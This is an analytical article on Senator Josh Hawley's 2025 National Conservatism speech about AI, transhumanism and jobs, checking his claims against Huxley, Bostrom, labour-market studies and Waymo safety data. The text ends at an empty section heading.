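# Josh Hawley's 2025 National Conservatism speech on AI and human dignity

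## What Hawley said, and to whom

On 4 September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told the National Conservatism Conference in Washington that technology companies were building artificial intelligence (AI) to serve an ideology that had no use for ordinary people, and that the law should make AI serve those people instead. Hawley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, which held a hearing in July 2025 on AI companies' use of copyrighted work. He has long been a critic of large technology firms. *Hawley calls on Congress to protect Americans from AI* (Albright, 2024) reported that he had asked at an earlier hearing how "normal people" could protect their work and their data. More than a year after the speech, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described his call for new AI rules as still at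 odds with many Republicans and with the White House.

The conference, usually called NatCon, is a recurring gathering of nationalist and socially conservative politicians and writers. The political theorist Yoram Hazony founded it in 2019, and the September 2025 meeting was the fifth. It ran for three days at a Westin hotel a few blocks from the White House and drew a record 1,253 registrations, according to the Washington Examiner's *NatCon 2025 boasts record-breaking registrations in first conference following Trump’s second victory* (2025). "Our friends are in power," Hazony told the opening session. Vice President JD Vance, for example, had given the keynote in 2021 and that year called Hazony "quite influential to me", as quoted in iNFOnews' *National conservatism asserts its dominance in Trump’s Washington*. Hawley's audience was therefore close to the administration, which was then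 courting the companies he attacked in his speech.

Hawley had spoken at NatCon several times before. At the first conference, he set cosmopolitan elites against the "great American middle" (Hawley, 2019, *Senator Josh Hawley's Speech at the National Conservatism Conference*). He spoke about manhood in 2021, the left's treatment of history in 2022, and Christian nationalism in 2024. In 2025 he drew the same contrast as in 2019, with the builders of AI in place of the cosmopolitan elites.

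### The argument

Hawley opened with the Epic of Gilgamesh, the Mesopotamian poem about a king of Uruk who comes to fear death. Gilgamesh seeks out a survivor of the great flood, learns of a plant that restores youth, finds it, loses it to a serpent, and goes home still mortal. Hawley took the moral to be that human dignity depends on human frailty. He then restated it in biblical terms, saying that people are "creatures, not deities" and that this is no failing.

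Hawley said the leaders of Silicon Valley are on the same quest as Gilgamesh. He attributed their fervour for AI to transhumanism, not money alone. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use science and technology to go beyond present human limits, including ageing and death. He traced it to a 1957 essay by the biologist Julian Huxley, which he read as a plan for the few. He reasoned that overcoming common limits ultimately means replacing common people. Farmers, assembly-line workers and construction workers earn their living with their bodies, he argued, and would have no place in a future "where all is silicon".

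Hawley then turned from religion to the republic. America, he said, "is a nation founded on the idea of the common man", his term for the ordinary working citizen, and it depends on that citizen's worth and liberty. He argued that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist" because transhumanism denies that worth and AI threatens that liberty.

On liberty, Hawley argued that over the past twenty years smartphones, social media and the algorithms that sell people's attention had each moved power "from us to them". He expected AI to continue the pattern by taking away work. He cited one chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could vanish within five years, said that self-driving vehicles would put truckers and taxi drivers out of work "near instantly", and named factory, fast-food and bank jobs as well. He saw this leading eventually to "a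 caste system of a new and cruel type", in which genetically modified people rule over everyone else.

That last step is hard to follow. Mass unemployment and concentrated wealth could plausibly lead to a class system, but genetic modification is a different technology. Hawley didn't explain how automated trucks and call centres would lead to it, beyond saying that the rulers would have AI's help.

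He then qualified all this as "only one possible future" and used earlier technologies to argue that law could produce a different one. Aeroplanes changed travel, but people still can't land them on driveways, and YouTube takes down videos that infringe copyright even though it changed media. Hawley wanted employers to use AI to make workers more productive, and was not asking the country to give it up.

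The argument can be restated as eight premises and a conclusion:

1. Human beings are mortal, limited creatures, and their dignity depends on those limits. (Religious and moral.)
2. The American republic rests on the worth and liberty of the common man. (Historical as a claim about the founding, moral as a claim about what the country owes its citizens.)
3. Transhumanists want to overcome the common human condition, and since Huxley they have meant this for an elite that holds ordinary people in contempt. (Historical.)
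4. Their creed drives much of the race to build AI. (Historical, in that it concerns the motives of living people.)
5. For two decades new technology has shifted power from the public to the companies that make it. (Historical.)
6. If nobody directs it, AI will put millions out of work and entrench the same companies, to the point of a caste system. (Predictive.)
7. A person for whom there is no work is not free. (Moral.)
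8. Law has made earlier technologies serve the public and can do the same with AI. (Historical, with a prediction built in.)

Conclusion: AI as companies now pursue it undermines America, and the country must act now to turn it to the service of ordinary people.

Hawley made two independent arguments. The one about worth relies on Huxley and the motives of technology executives. The one about liberty relies on market power and jobs, and would not be weakened even if every executive in Silicon Valley cared only about money. Hawley came close to granting this when he said that AI was fulfilling transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". On that reading, AI's effects matter regardless of what its builders believe. The argument about worth alone would support rather different laws from the ones he asked for, none of which concerns life extension or genetic engineering.

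### The four demands

Hawley asked for the following, in this order:

1. A guaranteed right for every American to pursue a vocation, by which he means meaningful work that lets a person support a family and live independently. Most jobs should be reserved for humans. Only humans should drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts, advise on critical medical treatments or act as legal agents.
2. Property rights in "specific forms of data", legal liability for companies that use that data, and full repeal of Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post.
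3. "Sensible guardrails" on the AI economy. Companies would have to report each time they replace a worker with a machine. The government would inspect all frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Enforceable technical standards would bar harmful interactions with minors, and lawmakers should "think seriously" about age checks for chatbots and agents.
4. No federal ban on state AI laws while Congress works on the rest.

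These differ in how close they are to being law. The right to a vocation is the most ambitious and the least developed. Hawley called it a right, then described it as a commitment "as a society" to see that every able-bodied American can find meaningful work. He did not say who would have to provide a job to someone without one, or who would decide whether the job was meaningful enough. The four reserved activities are concrete, but they fall far short of "most jobs". Hawley has been consistent about what the right excludes. In *Hawley Op-Ed*, a 2026 opinion article, he derived vocation from the Puritan idea of a calling and rejected a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, arguing that paying a man to do nothing deepens his problem.

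Hawley's demand about data links AI training to the repeal of Section 230, but the two are less related than he suggested. He called the training of AI on people's writing "the largest copyright theft in the history of the world". Whether it is theft depends largely on fair use, the US copyright rule that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Section 230 does not block copyright suits, because it does not affect intellectual property law. Repeal would matter for other kinds of claim, such as suits over harmful material that a platform hosts.

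Hawley was most specific about children. He cited Meta's internal rules, which had allowed its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with minors, and the suicide of a teenager who had been talking to ChatGPT. But he was firm only about the technical standards, and treated age verification as something to consider.

The demand about state laws concerns preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In the summer of 2025, Congress nearly passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that the provision cleared the House before many people had noticed it, and that its opponents then ranged from Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon. "Well, we killed it on the Senate floor," Hawley said. He defended the states' power on grounds of federalism, but his demand covered only the period before Congress acts, and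 he did not say what should happen to state laws afterwards.

### The script and the spoken words

On 8 September, Senator Hawley's office published *ICYMI* (2025), with excerpts from the speech and a link to the full remarks. The complete prepared text also circulated on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where AI risk is a regular subject, and the conference released a video. Press reports quote enough of the spoken version to show where Hawley departed from his prepared text.

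Hawley departed most from his script in the passage on data. The script put the copyrighted material used to train AI models at 22 times the contents of a full Library of Congress. The Blaze's *'Transhumanist goals': Sen. Josh Hawley reveals shocking statistic about LLM data scraping* reports that Hawley repeated this about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and then put "a finer point" on it by saying they had "ingested every published word in every language known to man already". This claim goes much further than the Library of Congress figure, which concerns only volume, and it is false if even one published book has never been scanned. He then told the authors in the room that all their works "have already been taken", which he could not have known for each of them.

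Hawley also departed from the script in smaller ways. In the script, he asks whether the promised new jobs would consist of sweeping floors at a data centre; in UnHerd (2025), he adds "Mining rare earths in Greenland?" Near the end, the script warns that people who try to transcend their humanity risk losing it. Hawley added that they risk "enslaving everyone around them", which returned the closing lesson of Gilgamesh to domination, whereas the written version addressed only the consequences for the seekers themselves. In *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists’ Contempt for Common People* (Adams, 2025), the line about driving ends with "for example", so the reserved jobs sound like a sample rather than a complete list.

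Some differences from the script are probably reporters' mistakes. UnHerd names the novelist Aldous Huxley where the script names his brother Julian. Adams has "common laws" where the script has "common loves". In The Blaze, limits make people "something better and powerful", but Hawley had written "better than powerful", which means nearly the opposite. None of the three outlets mentioned the demand about state laws, and neither did the excerpts from Hawley's office, although it was the only one of his four demands on which he could already point to a win.

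### The rest of the conference

Hostility to AI was common at the conference well before Hawley spoke on its last day. In her report for The Verge, *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*, Nguyen counted nearly half the panels as explicitly about technology. (Remmelt (2025) reposted excerpts under the same title on the forum LessWrong, and similar excerpts appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum.) In Tuesday's opening speech, Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute said a transhumanist conservative was a contradiction in terms. The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025) quotes her advice to young men of the "Tech Right" who were tempted by gene-edited babies: "throw away your phones and talk to more girls."

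Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, went much further than Hawley would. He called AI developers "betrayers of our species" and "apostates to our faith", and he wanted a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Later that day he took the microphone to confront Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data-analysis company Palantir, who had just compared technology founders to the Founding Fathers. Miller told him that the AI industry shared "virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism". Sankar agreed that Silicon Valley's secular culture had filled a "God-shaped hole" with faith in artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most tasks. But he denied that AI had to lead to a transhumanist future, and described it as a tool for enterprising Americans.

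Michael Toscano, director of the Family First Technology Initiative, came closest to Hawley's concern with work. He attacked the argument that America must accelerate AI to beat China, and proposed that conservatives draw on labour unions' experience with new machines. Nguyen called the union proposal an idea that was formerly heretical in such circles. Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, conceded in the closing remarks that AI "could have tremendous upsides", but then compared it to a bottomless pit. He did not want Silicon Valley making decisions for the American people.

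Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and was among the few optimists present, dissented. He told Nguyen that conservatives could have a reasonable discussion about making chatbots safer for children, but not if their real aim was "a sort of religious war against technology and technologists". Hawley's speech proposed standards for children, the kind of measure Ball was willing to discuss, but it also spoke of serpents and false gods, the kind of language that worried him. Brad Littlejohn, in WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*, read Hawley more kindly, as attacking an ideology without denouncing the technology itself.

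That evening, a few blocks away, Trump hosted a dinner for the industry's leaders. *Meet all 33 Silicon Valley power players at Trump’s high-profile tech dinner* (Smith, 2025) lists 33 people including the president, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Tim Cook of Apple. The dinner was planned for the Rose Garden, where Smith and WORLD both place it, but bad weather moved it indoors, as PBS's *Trump will host top tech CEOs except Musk* reported. The Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks Prior to a Dinner for Technology Business Leaders* (2025) records Trump speaking in the State Dining Room at 7:08 p.m. The guests took turns praising him at a time when, according to Axios' *Big Tech elite lavish praise on Trump at White House dinner* (2025), technology leaders were pressing for a hands-off approach to AI. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company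 Hawley had begun investigating the month before over its chatbots and children, sat next to the president and promised to invest $600 billion in the United States through 2028. Sankar also attended, two days after Miller had confronted him at the Westin.

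## The charge of transhumanism, checked against its sources

Hawley's evidence that transhumanists despise ordinary people comes almost entirely from Julian Huxley's short 1957 essay "Transhumanism", which the journal Ethics in Progress reprinted in full as Huxley (2015), *Transhumanism*. Most of the lines Hawley quoted mean something different in the essay.

| Huxley's words | What Hawley took them to mean | What Huxley was discussing |
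|---|---|---|
| "in a few of us human beings" | An elite will lead humanity to its new state | Where in the universe self-awareness has arisen so far |
| "the business of evolution" | The universe has put some men in charge, not all | A job that falls to the whole species, which cannot refuse it |
| "modern control of physical nature" | The means by which man will transcend himself | A comparison: knowledge could raise human life as science raised our ancestors' |
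| "quality of people, not mere quantity" | Science must deliver the right sort of person | The need for a policy to slow population growth |
| "ugly or depressing towns are immoral" | Beauty matters and working people do not | The need to give people better surroundings |

Hawley relied most on the words "a few of us", which he called "the clue". His quotation joins part of Huxley's first sentence to the end of the second, omitting Huxley's statement that this self-awareness was arising "in one tiny fragment of the universe". Huxley then wondered whether it had also arisen on other planets. He did imply that few people yet understood evolution, which is somewhat condescending, but he gave those few no power over anyone.

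Hawley also left out the passages that count against his reading. Huxley defined transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He wrote that the species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity", where before only scattered individuals had done so, and he asked how to bring out the latent capacities of "the ordinary man and woman". He used Hawley's own term when he wrote that science had shown "the Common Man all over the world" what was physically possible, and he welcomed the unrest of poor people who no longer accepted hunger and chronic disease. His methods were mainly education, better surroundings and spiritual training. The essay contains nothing about genes, thinking machines or living forever.

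### Huxley's eugenics

Hawley twice called Huxley a eugenicist, and he was right. Eugenics was the movement to improve human heredity by influencing who has children, and the historian Ingrid Dunér describes Huxley's long work for it in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (2025). In the 1920s he supported segregating and sterilising people whom doctors then labelled "feebleminded", and he wanted society to control the individual's right to have children. In 1929 he and the psychiatrist C. P. Blacker planned a sterilisation clinic at a London hospital, but legal problems stopped them. Two years later he and H. G. Wells wrote that people they considered unteachable could be "bribed or otherwise persuaded" to accept sterilisation. He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, so he had not given up eugenics when he published the essay.

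Huxley also attacked class and race prejudice among eugenicists. In the 1930s he argued that poor people were shorter because of bad conditions, not bad heredity, and he wanted better food, schooling and opportunities for everyone. Dunér explains that he wanted this partly for the sake of eugenics, because he thought a truly scientific eugenics could begin only when conditions were equal and the differences that remained were hereditary. She disagrees with the historian Marianne Sommer, who held that for Huxley the eugenic steering of evolution had mostly become a matter for the future.

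This makes the generous passages of the 1957 essay harder to take at face value. Huxley could want to develop everyone's capacities and still want some people to have no children. The phrase "quality of people" introduces a point about population growth, but eugenicists had talked about the quality of populations for decades, as Huxley knew. The journalist Montgomery Belgion objected long before Hawley, complaining in 1934 that Huxley and other technocrats wanted to decide which people were socially inefficient and weed them out.

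The sources support part of Hawley's charge. Huxley, who gave transhumanism its best-known early statement, believed that experts could judge who ought to reproduce, and Hawley could have proved this from Huxley's other writings. Hawley was also right that Huxley thought of transhumanism as a religion, since Dunér describes Huxley sketching it in 1951 as a new religion for the future. But Hawley also said Huxley was "explicit" in wanting to transcend farmers and construction workers, and nothing in Huxley's essay supports that.

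### From Huxley to the AI companies

The connection between Huxley and today's technology executives is loose. Dunér dates the present transhumanist movement to the mid-1970s and notes that its members seldom refer to Huxley at length. She argues that they share a way of thinking with him, which is a weaker claim than saying he influenced them, and she says little about AI. Huxley's eugenics is therefore poor evidence of why anyone is building AI now. The builders' and investors' own statements about themselves are better evidence.

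Hawley quoted the claim that AI "will save the world" without naming its author, the investor Marc Andreessen. The claim is poor evidence for transhumanism. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen called AI "a computer program like any other", which people own and control, and promised every child a patient AI tutor. He did hope for cures for all diseases, but he mentioned religious zeal only to explain the people who fear AI, whom he likened to California's cults.

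A text from later the same year, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), would have supported Hawley's charge better. In it, Andreessen promised "a far superior way of living, and of being", wrote of "overcoming nature", and headed one section "Becoming Technological Supermen". But he also denied being a utopian and said he took people as they are. He rejected a universal basic income, arguing much as Hawley did that people are meant to be useful and proud. He thought the human population could grow to 50 billion or more and wanted it to, whereas Huxley had feared a "flood" of people.

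Sam Altman of OpenAI has come closer to what Hawley described. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Altman predicted that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants" and called a merger with machines "probably our best-case scenario". His reason was that humans and AI would end up in conflict if both wanted to be the dominant species. He defined the merger broadly enough to include both electrodes in the brain and close friendship with a chatbot. In June 2025 he was still writing that "the merge happens slowly", TechRadar reported. A year later he said OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasted that statement with the 2017 post.

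The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel fit the description at least as well. Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045, a forecast Fortune (2026) revisited when AI leaders began to talk about it again. When the columnist Ross Douthat suggested to Thiel that he would surely prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it (The Nation, 2025).

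The ambition Hawley describes is real, and some of the people who hold it are very powerful. But the evidence is a handful of quotations from men who often speak in public. It doesn't show that "untold numbers" of technologists agree, or that companies would spend less on AI if nobody held this ambition. Douthat asked Thiel whether the talk was just hype to raise money.

Hawley's remark that AI fulfils transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe" avoids this problem, but it depends on what counts as a transhumanist goal. The goal is usually to go beyond human limits, and a driver who loses a job to software has the same body and lifespan as before. Job losses count as a transhumanist goal only if transhumanism means replacing common people, which is how Hawley defined it. His office likewise described it as an ideology that seeks to "concentrate power among a small elite". Under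 these definitions, the charge means only that AI will eliminate jobs and enrich a few people.

The genetic caste depends on still more conditions. AI would have to help make heritable enhancement safe and effective, the rich would have to keep it to themselves, and their children would have to turn it into political power. AI could plausibly speed up the biological research, but who gets the result would depend on medical law and prices, neither of which Hawley discussed. The caste is therefore a forecast about reproductive medicine that AI might bring about sooner, rather than a forecast about AI itself.

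### Do limits make people good and free?

Hawley's argument about dignity, which ended the speech, does not depend on what anyone in Silicon Valley believes. He argued that our limits "make us good" because frailty teaches humility, failure teaches perseverance and suffering teaches compassion. He said they also "keep us free" because there is only one God, so no person or class may rule over the rest.

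The step about freedom is really about equality. It would still hold if everyone lived for 500 years, as long as nobody claimed to be a god. Long life might still threaten freedom in practice, since a ruling class that never died would be hard to remove. Hawley hinted at this when he said transhumanists want to rule "forever".

He expanded on the step about goodness in an interview with the magazine Compact on 26 February 2026. He said people marry, make friends and spend years raising children because they need each other, and they need each other because they are limited. He argued that technology that removed this need would remove something fundamental. He made an exception for medicine, saying that curing cancer would be "wonderful", but talk of living "five times as long or forever" made him nervous. He gave no principle for where the danger begins. This leaves a gap in his argument,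 because researchers who cured the diseases of old age one at a time could make very long lives possible without setting out to abolish frailty.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had answered arguments of this kind twenty years before the speech. Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, was replying to critics of human enhancement such as Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama. Nature's gifts are "sometimes poisoned", he wrote, and people rightly refuse cancer and dementia. He put ageing on the same list, which is where he and Hawley part. He then separated two meanings of dignity:

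- Dignity as moral status is the right to a basic level of respect. Western societies have extended full status to women, to men without property and to non-white people, and nobody else had to lose it. Bostrom thought they could extend it again to "posthumans", his word for descendants with far greater health or intellect.
- Dignity as excellence is a quality of character, which people already have in very different degrees. Bostrom saw no reason why posthumans could not have more of it than we do.

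I think Bostrom's answer on moral status holds even if we accept Hawley's premises, because Hawley bases equal worth on people's relation to God, and a longer life would not change that. The question of character is harder, because Bostrom didn't explain what would teach compassion to beings who hardly ever suffer. But Hawley didn't show that suffering is necessary. It makes some people bitter, and others are kind without having suffered much. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* makes a related complaint about another of Bostrom's essays, which drew on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai's account of dignity as a quality but left out Kolnai's warnings about this kind of posthuman world.

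Bostrom also answered the fear of a caste. He pointed out that the tallest nine-tenths of the population could in principle enslave the shortest tenth, but laws and institutions prevent it. He expected a continuum of modified and unmodified people, not two species. He called the coercive eugenics of the last century thoroughly discredited and wanted enhancements to be widely available, which contradicts Hawley's claim that transhumanism is elitist "by definition". His wish doesn't guarantee wide access, however, and he admitted that inequity and discrimination could become serious problems.

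He was most cautious about a being, perhaps a superintelligent machine, that could take over the planet, a case closer to Hawley's worry about power. In 2005 he regarded this as science fiction for the time being, but he thought that anyone planning to launch such a machine should first have to make a strong case that doing so was safer than the alternative. That requirement is close to Hawley's demand for government inspection of frontier systems.

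### Objections from the right

Some conservatives thought Hawley had chosen the wrong target. *The Severe Downsides of 'Transhumanism' Paranoia*, published in The American Conservative, calls transhumanism a "fringe notion" and a "useful foil" for Hawley's populism, much as communism helped conservatives promote their ideas during the Cold War. It describes longevity enthusiasts such as Bryan Johnson as odd but mostly harmless, and says Trump's voters care about immigration and "wokeness".

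"Fringe" seems the wrong word for a view that Altman and Thiel have at least entertained. Even a rare belief can matter if the people who hold it run or fund the leading laboratories. The article's objection that "transhumanism" is too broad a term is stronger. Hawley used it for youth serums, uploaded minds, gene editing and the automation of fast-food jobs, and few people want or fear all four for the same reason.

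James Pethokoukis (2025), in *Luddite's lament*, accused Hawley of inconsistency. In a 2019 newspaper article, Hawley had complained that American innovation had grown shallow and called for a return to dreams of curing diseases and reaching the stars. Pethokoukis replied that technology companies had since restored American spaceflight and built AI that might help with both dreams, yet Hawley described AI as mostly a transhumanist plot. "Plot" overstates Hawley's view, since he allowed that AI's boosters might believe something else. But Hawley was inconsistent about curing disease. In the 2025 speech he treated talk of curing every known disease as insincere, and five months later he told Compact that such cures were among AI's most exciting uses.

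Brad Littlejohn's distinction between the ideology and the technology fits most of the speech, but Hawley ties the two together when he says that AI serves transhumanist goals whatever its boosters believe. Writing in WORLD, Littlejohn also called it a "tired and unhelpful cliché" to say that AI is just a tool. He preferred to say that people can still steer it, for now.

### The covenant of 2026

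By the following summer Hawley was calling AI a tool himself. In early June 2026 he gave the keynote at a gala in Washington for American Compass, the think tank where Littlejohn works. About 500 people attended, including administration officials and senior aides to Vance. The Dispatch interpreted the speech as an implicit indictment of Vance's closeness to Silicon Valley investors. Hawley made the same case at greater length in "The American Covenant's Answer to AI," an essay for the religious magazine *First Things*.

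Hawley then based his argument on a national covenant. He dated the birth of America to 1630, when Puritans aboard the ship Arbella pledged to live under the laws of God. Their leader, John Winthrop, distinguished the liberty to do what is "good, just, and honest" from the licence of the strong to do as they please. Hawley traced Winthrop's kind of liberty through the Homestead Act of 1862, which offered public land to anyone willing to work it, and the campaign for an eight-hour day. He argued that AI could serve either liberty or licence, and that the country had to choose between them.

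The word "transhumanism" does not appear in the essay, in the Compact interview or in the extracts from the gala speech that Senator Josh Hawley's office published as *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026). Huxley and the genetic caste are also absent. Hawley instead described a K-shaped economy, with investors and engineers on the rising arm and truck drivers and paralegals on the falling one. He now said the creed of the "barons of big tech" was that might makes right. He kept parts of the older argument, saying that people are made in the image of God and calling the concentration of power through AI "the oldest temptation in the human story, dressed now in silicon".

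The change gives some support to the charge that transhumanism was a foil, because Hawley could evidently make his case without it. But he may just have been adapting to his audience, and the Compact interview shows that he still disliked the ambition to live forever. Either way, the change improves his argument, because it no longer depends on executives' private beliefs, and readers can use statistics to check whether an economic divide exists.

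Hawley's argument is inconsistent about AI and selective about history. He wrote that AI is "not inherently anything" but, a few lines later, that if left to itself it "will choose the appetite", which a tool cannot do. He chose unflattering quotations from Huxley but flattering ones from Winthrop. He presented the Puritans as leaving behind a world in which the prince was born to rule and the peasant to work, but Winthrop told the colonists in 1630 that God had made some people rich and others poor, and some high in power and others subject to them.

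## Jobs and driverless vehicles: forecasts and measurements

Hawley cited a chief executive on white-collar jobs without naming him. This was almost certainly Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Amodei made the prediction in an interview for Axios's *Behind the Curtain*, published on 28 May 2025. Axios paraphrased him as saying that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years.

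Hawley reported Amodei's forecast fairly. He kept the word "could" and used the longest period in the forecast, which ends in May 2030. But the forecast is vague about what counts as an entry-level job, and about whether a job counts as lost when a company stops hiring for it or only when it lays someone off. Amodei was talking about jobs in technology, finance, law and consulting. Hawley cited nobody for his predictions about fast-food workers and drivers.

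Amodei benefits if people believe his products can do professional work, and he told Axios that critics accuse him of hype. But he has also proposed a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue, which would cost him money. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how his emphasis has shifted since. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that when AI does 90% of a job, people expand the remaining 10% and become far more productive. In June he again warned that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

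### What the labour data show

Unemployment in the United States was 4.0% in November 2026, far below 10%, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), although hiring had stalled. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market so far. Lichtenberg reports McCrory's finding that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers.

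The youngest workers have done worse. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample included between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at a time. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, then measured the change in employment since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

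Since 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and risen about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than it would be if those jobs had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment across all ages in the sample rose about 6%.

Most of the 19% gap comes from firms hiring fewer of these young people, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of them lost their jobs. It is also not clear that AI caused the gap. The evidence for AI as the cause is that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use it to automate tasks, and that the gap grew from 15% to 19% in the year after July 2025, long after interest rates had peaked. But exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks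 after adjusting for education. It is also larger in the ADP sample, which leans towards large firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and decline to make predictions from them.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) that youth hiring in Canada also fell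 in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something other than AI was reducing it.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month. For American unemployment to rise from 4% to 10%, roughly ten million more people would have to be out of work. But the count depends on what companies choose to say. Some may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, while others may prefer not to mention it. The count also leaves out graduates who were never hired, the group that the Stanford data mostly cover.

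None of this evidence settles a forecast that runs to 2030. If the gap for young workers kept widening by four points a year, it would reach about 35% by then. That would be a shortfall relative to other jobs, not the loss of half the jobs covered by the forecast. But Amodei didn't forecast a steady trend. Axios described a period in which little seems to happen until business leaders see the savings and replace people "almost overnight". Payroll records from 2026 can't rule out such a jump in 2028. McCrory doubts a jump because AI's abilities are uneven. He found no occupation in the Labor Department's classification for which Claude handles every task, and complex work still needs people to direct the system and catch its errors. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year, but he allowed for much greater disruption if AI begins to automate innovation.

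Hawley had grounds to worry about entry-level work, and the evidence has grown since he spoke, but "millions of Americans out of work" is still a forecast.

### How many drivers, and how soon

Hawley said there were 3.5 million truckers in the country, which is about right on a broad definition. Spear (2026), head of the American Trucking Associations, an employers' group, told a Senate subcommittee that there were more than 3.6 million professional truck drivers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the number of heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers alone at about 2.2 million, and long-haul automation threatens these drivers most directly.

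His next number is much weaker. He said, without giving a source, that "twice as many more" earn money driving for companies like Uber. Taken literally, that means about seven million people, or more than 4% of everyone with a job in the United States. The true figure is hard to determine because many of these drivers are self-employed and work only a few hours a week. For the same reason, it would be wrong to count each driver's work as a livelihood that automation could destroy.

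Hawley's prediction that drivers would lose their work "near instantly" has not come true so far. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* still described vehicles that need little or no attention from a driver as generally limited to specific services in select cities. Trucks are further behind, but *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) described them in August as moving from testing to deployment. That month the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, sued several California agencies over the state's rules for self-driving trucks (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*).

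### Would human drivers be safer?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, answered Hawley's line that only humans should drive by pointing to road deaths. More than 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, nearly 1,000 of them in Missouri, and human error contributes to at least nine in ten accidents. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had covered 71 million miles without a human driver by March 2025 and reported more than 78% fewer crashes in every category examined. Cato concluded that the same trend nationwide would save more than 30,000 lives a year.

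Cato's answer of 31,200 is 78% of 40,000. It holds only if driverless vehicles do all the driving in the country, deaths fall by the same proportion as the crashes Waymo measured, and a taxi's record in a few cities carries over to rural highways. The result also depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. A worked example on Waymo's site, at the same mileage, uses a benchmark that gives 71% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment. With that figure, Cato's answer drops to 28,400.

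The record has become much stronger since. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies that about three happened where about 58 were expected. Crashes causing any injury fell 82%. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, said in Waymo (2026) that the consistency across cities strengthened the conclusions. The R Street Institute's *D.C. Republicans cast principles aside for stone age neo-Luddism* quotes a study by the insurer Swiss Re that found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than among drivers overall.

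This still doesn't measure deaths. Waymo puts fatal crashes in the same category as serious injuries, and even 271 million miles is a short distance for counting deaths alone. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, so 40,000 deaths a year is one for every 80 million miles. At that rate, average drivers would have had between three and four deaths over Waymo's whole distance.

The figures also can't be assumed to hold on other roads. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and its cities get no appreciable snow. Quartz reports that the vehicles keep to pre-mapped urban roads and that critics want more independent evaluation, since much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. In Waymo's breakdown by crash type, nearly half of the injury crashes avoided, 389 out of 841, were collisions between vehicles at intersections, which freeways don't have. Rear-end crashes fell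 by only 48%. The data contain no long-haul trucks, which are much heavier than taxis and take longer to stop.

Less data is available from other companies. The *AV Safety Data Act*, a summary from Senator Ed Markey's office, calls the data the industry reports "woefully incomplete" and proposes monthly reports that include miles driven, which are needed to interpret crash counts.

Hawley has said that autonomous vehicles are "not safe". There is now strong evidence that he is wrong about Waymo's taxis on city streets, but nobody has comparable evidence either way about trucks on interstate highways.

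### Safety and livelihoods

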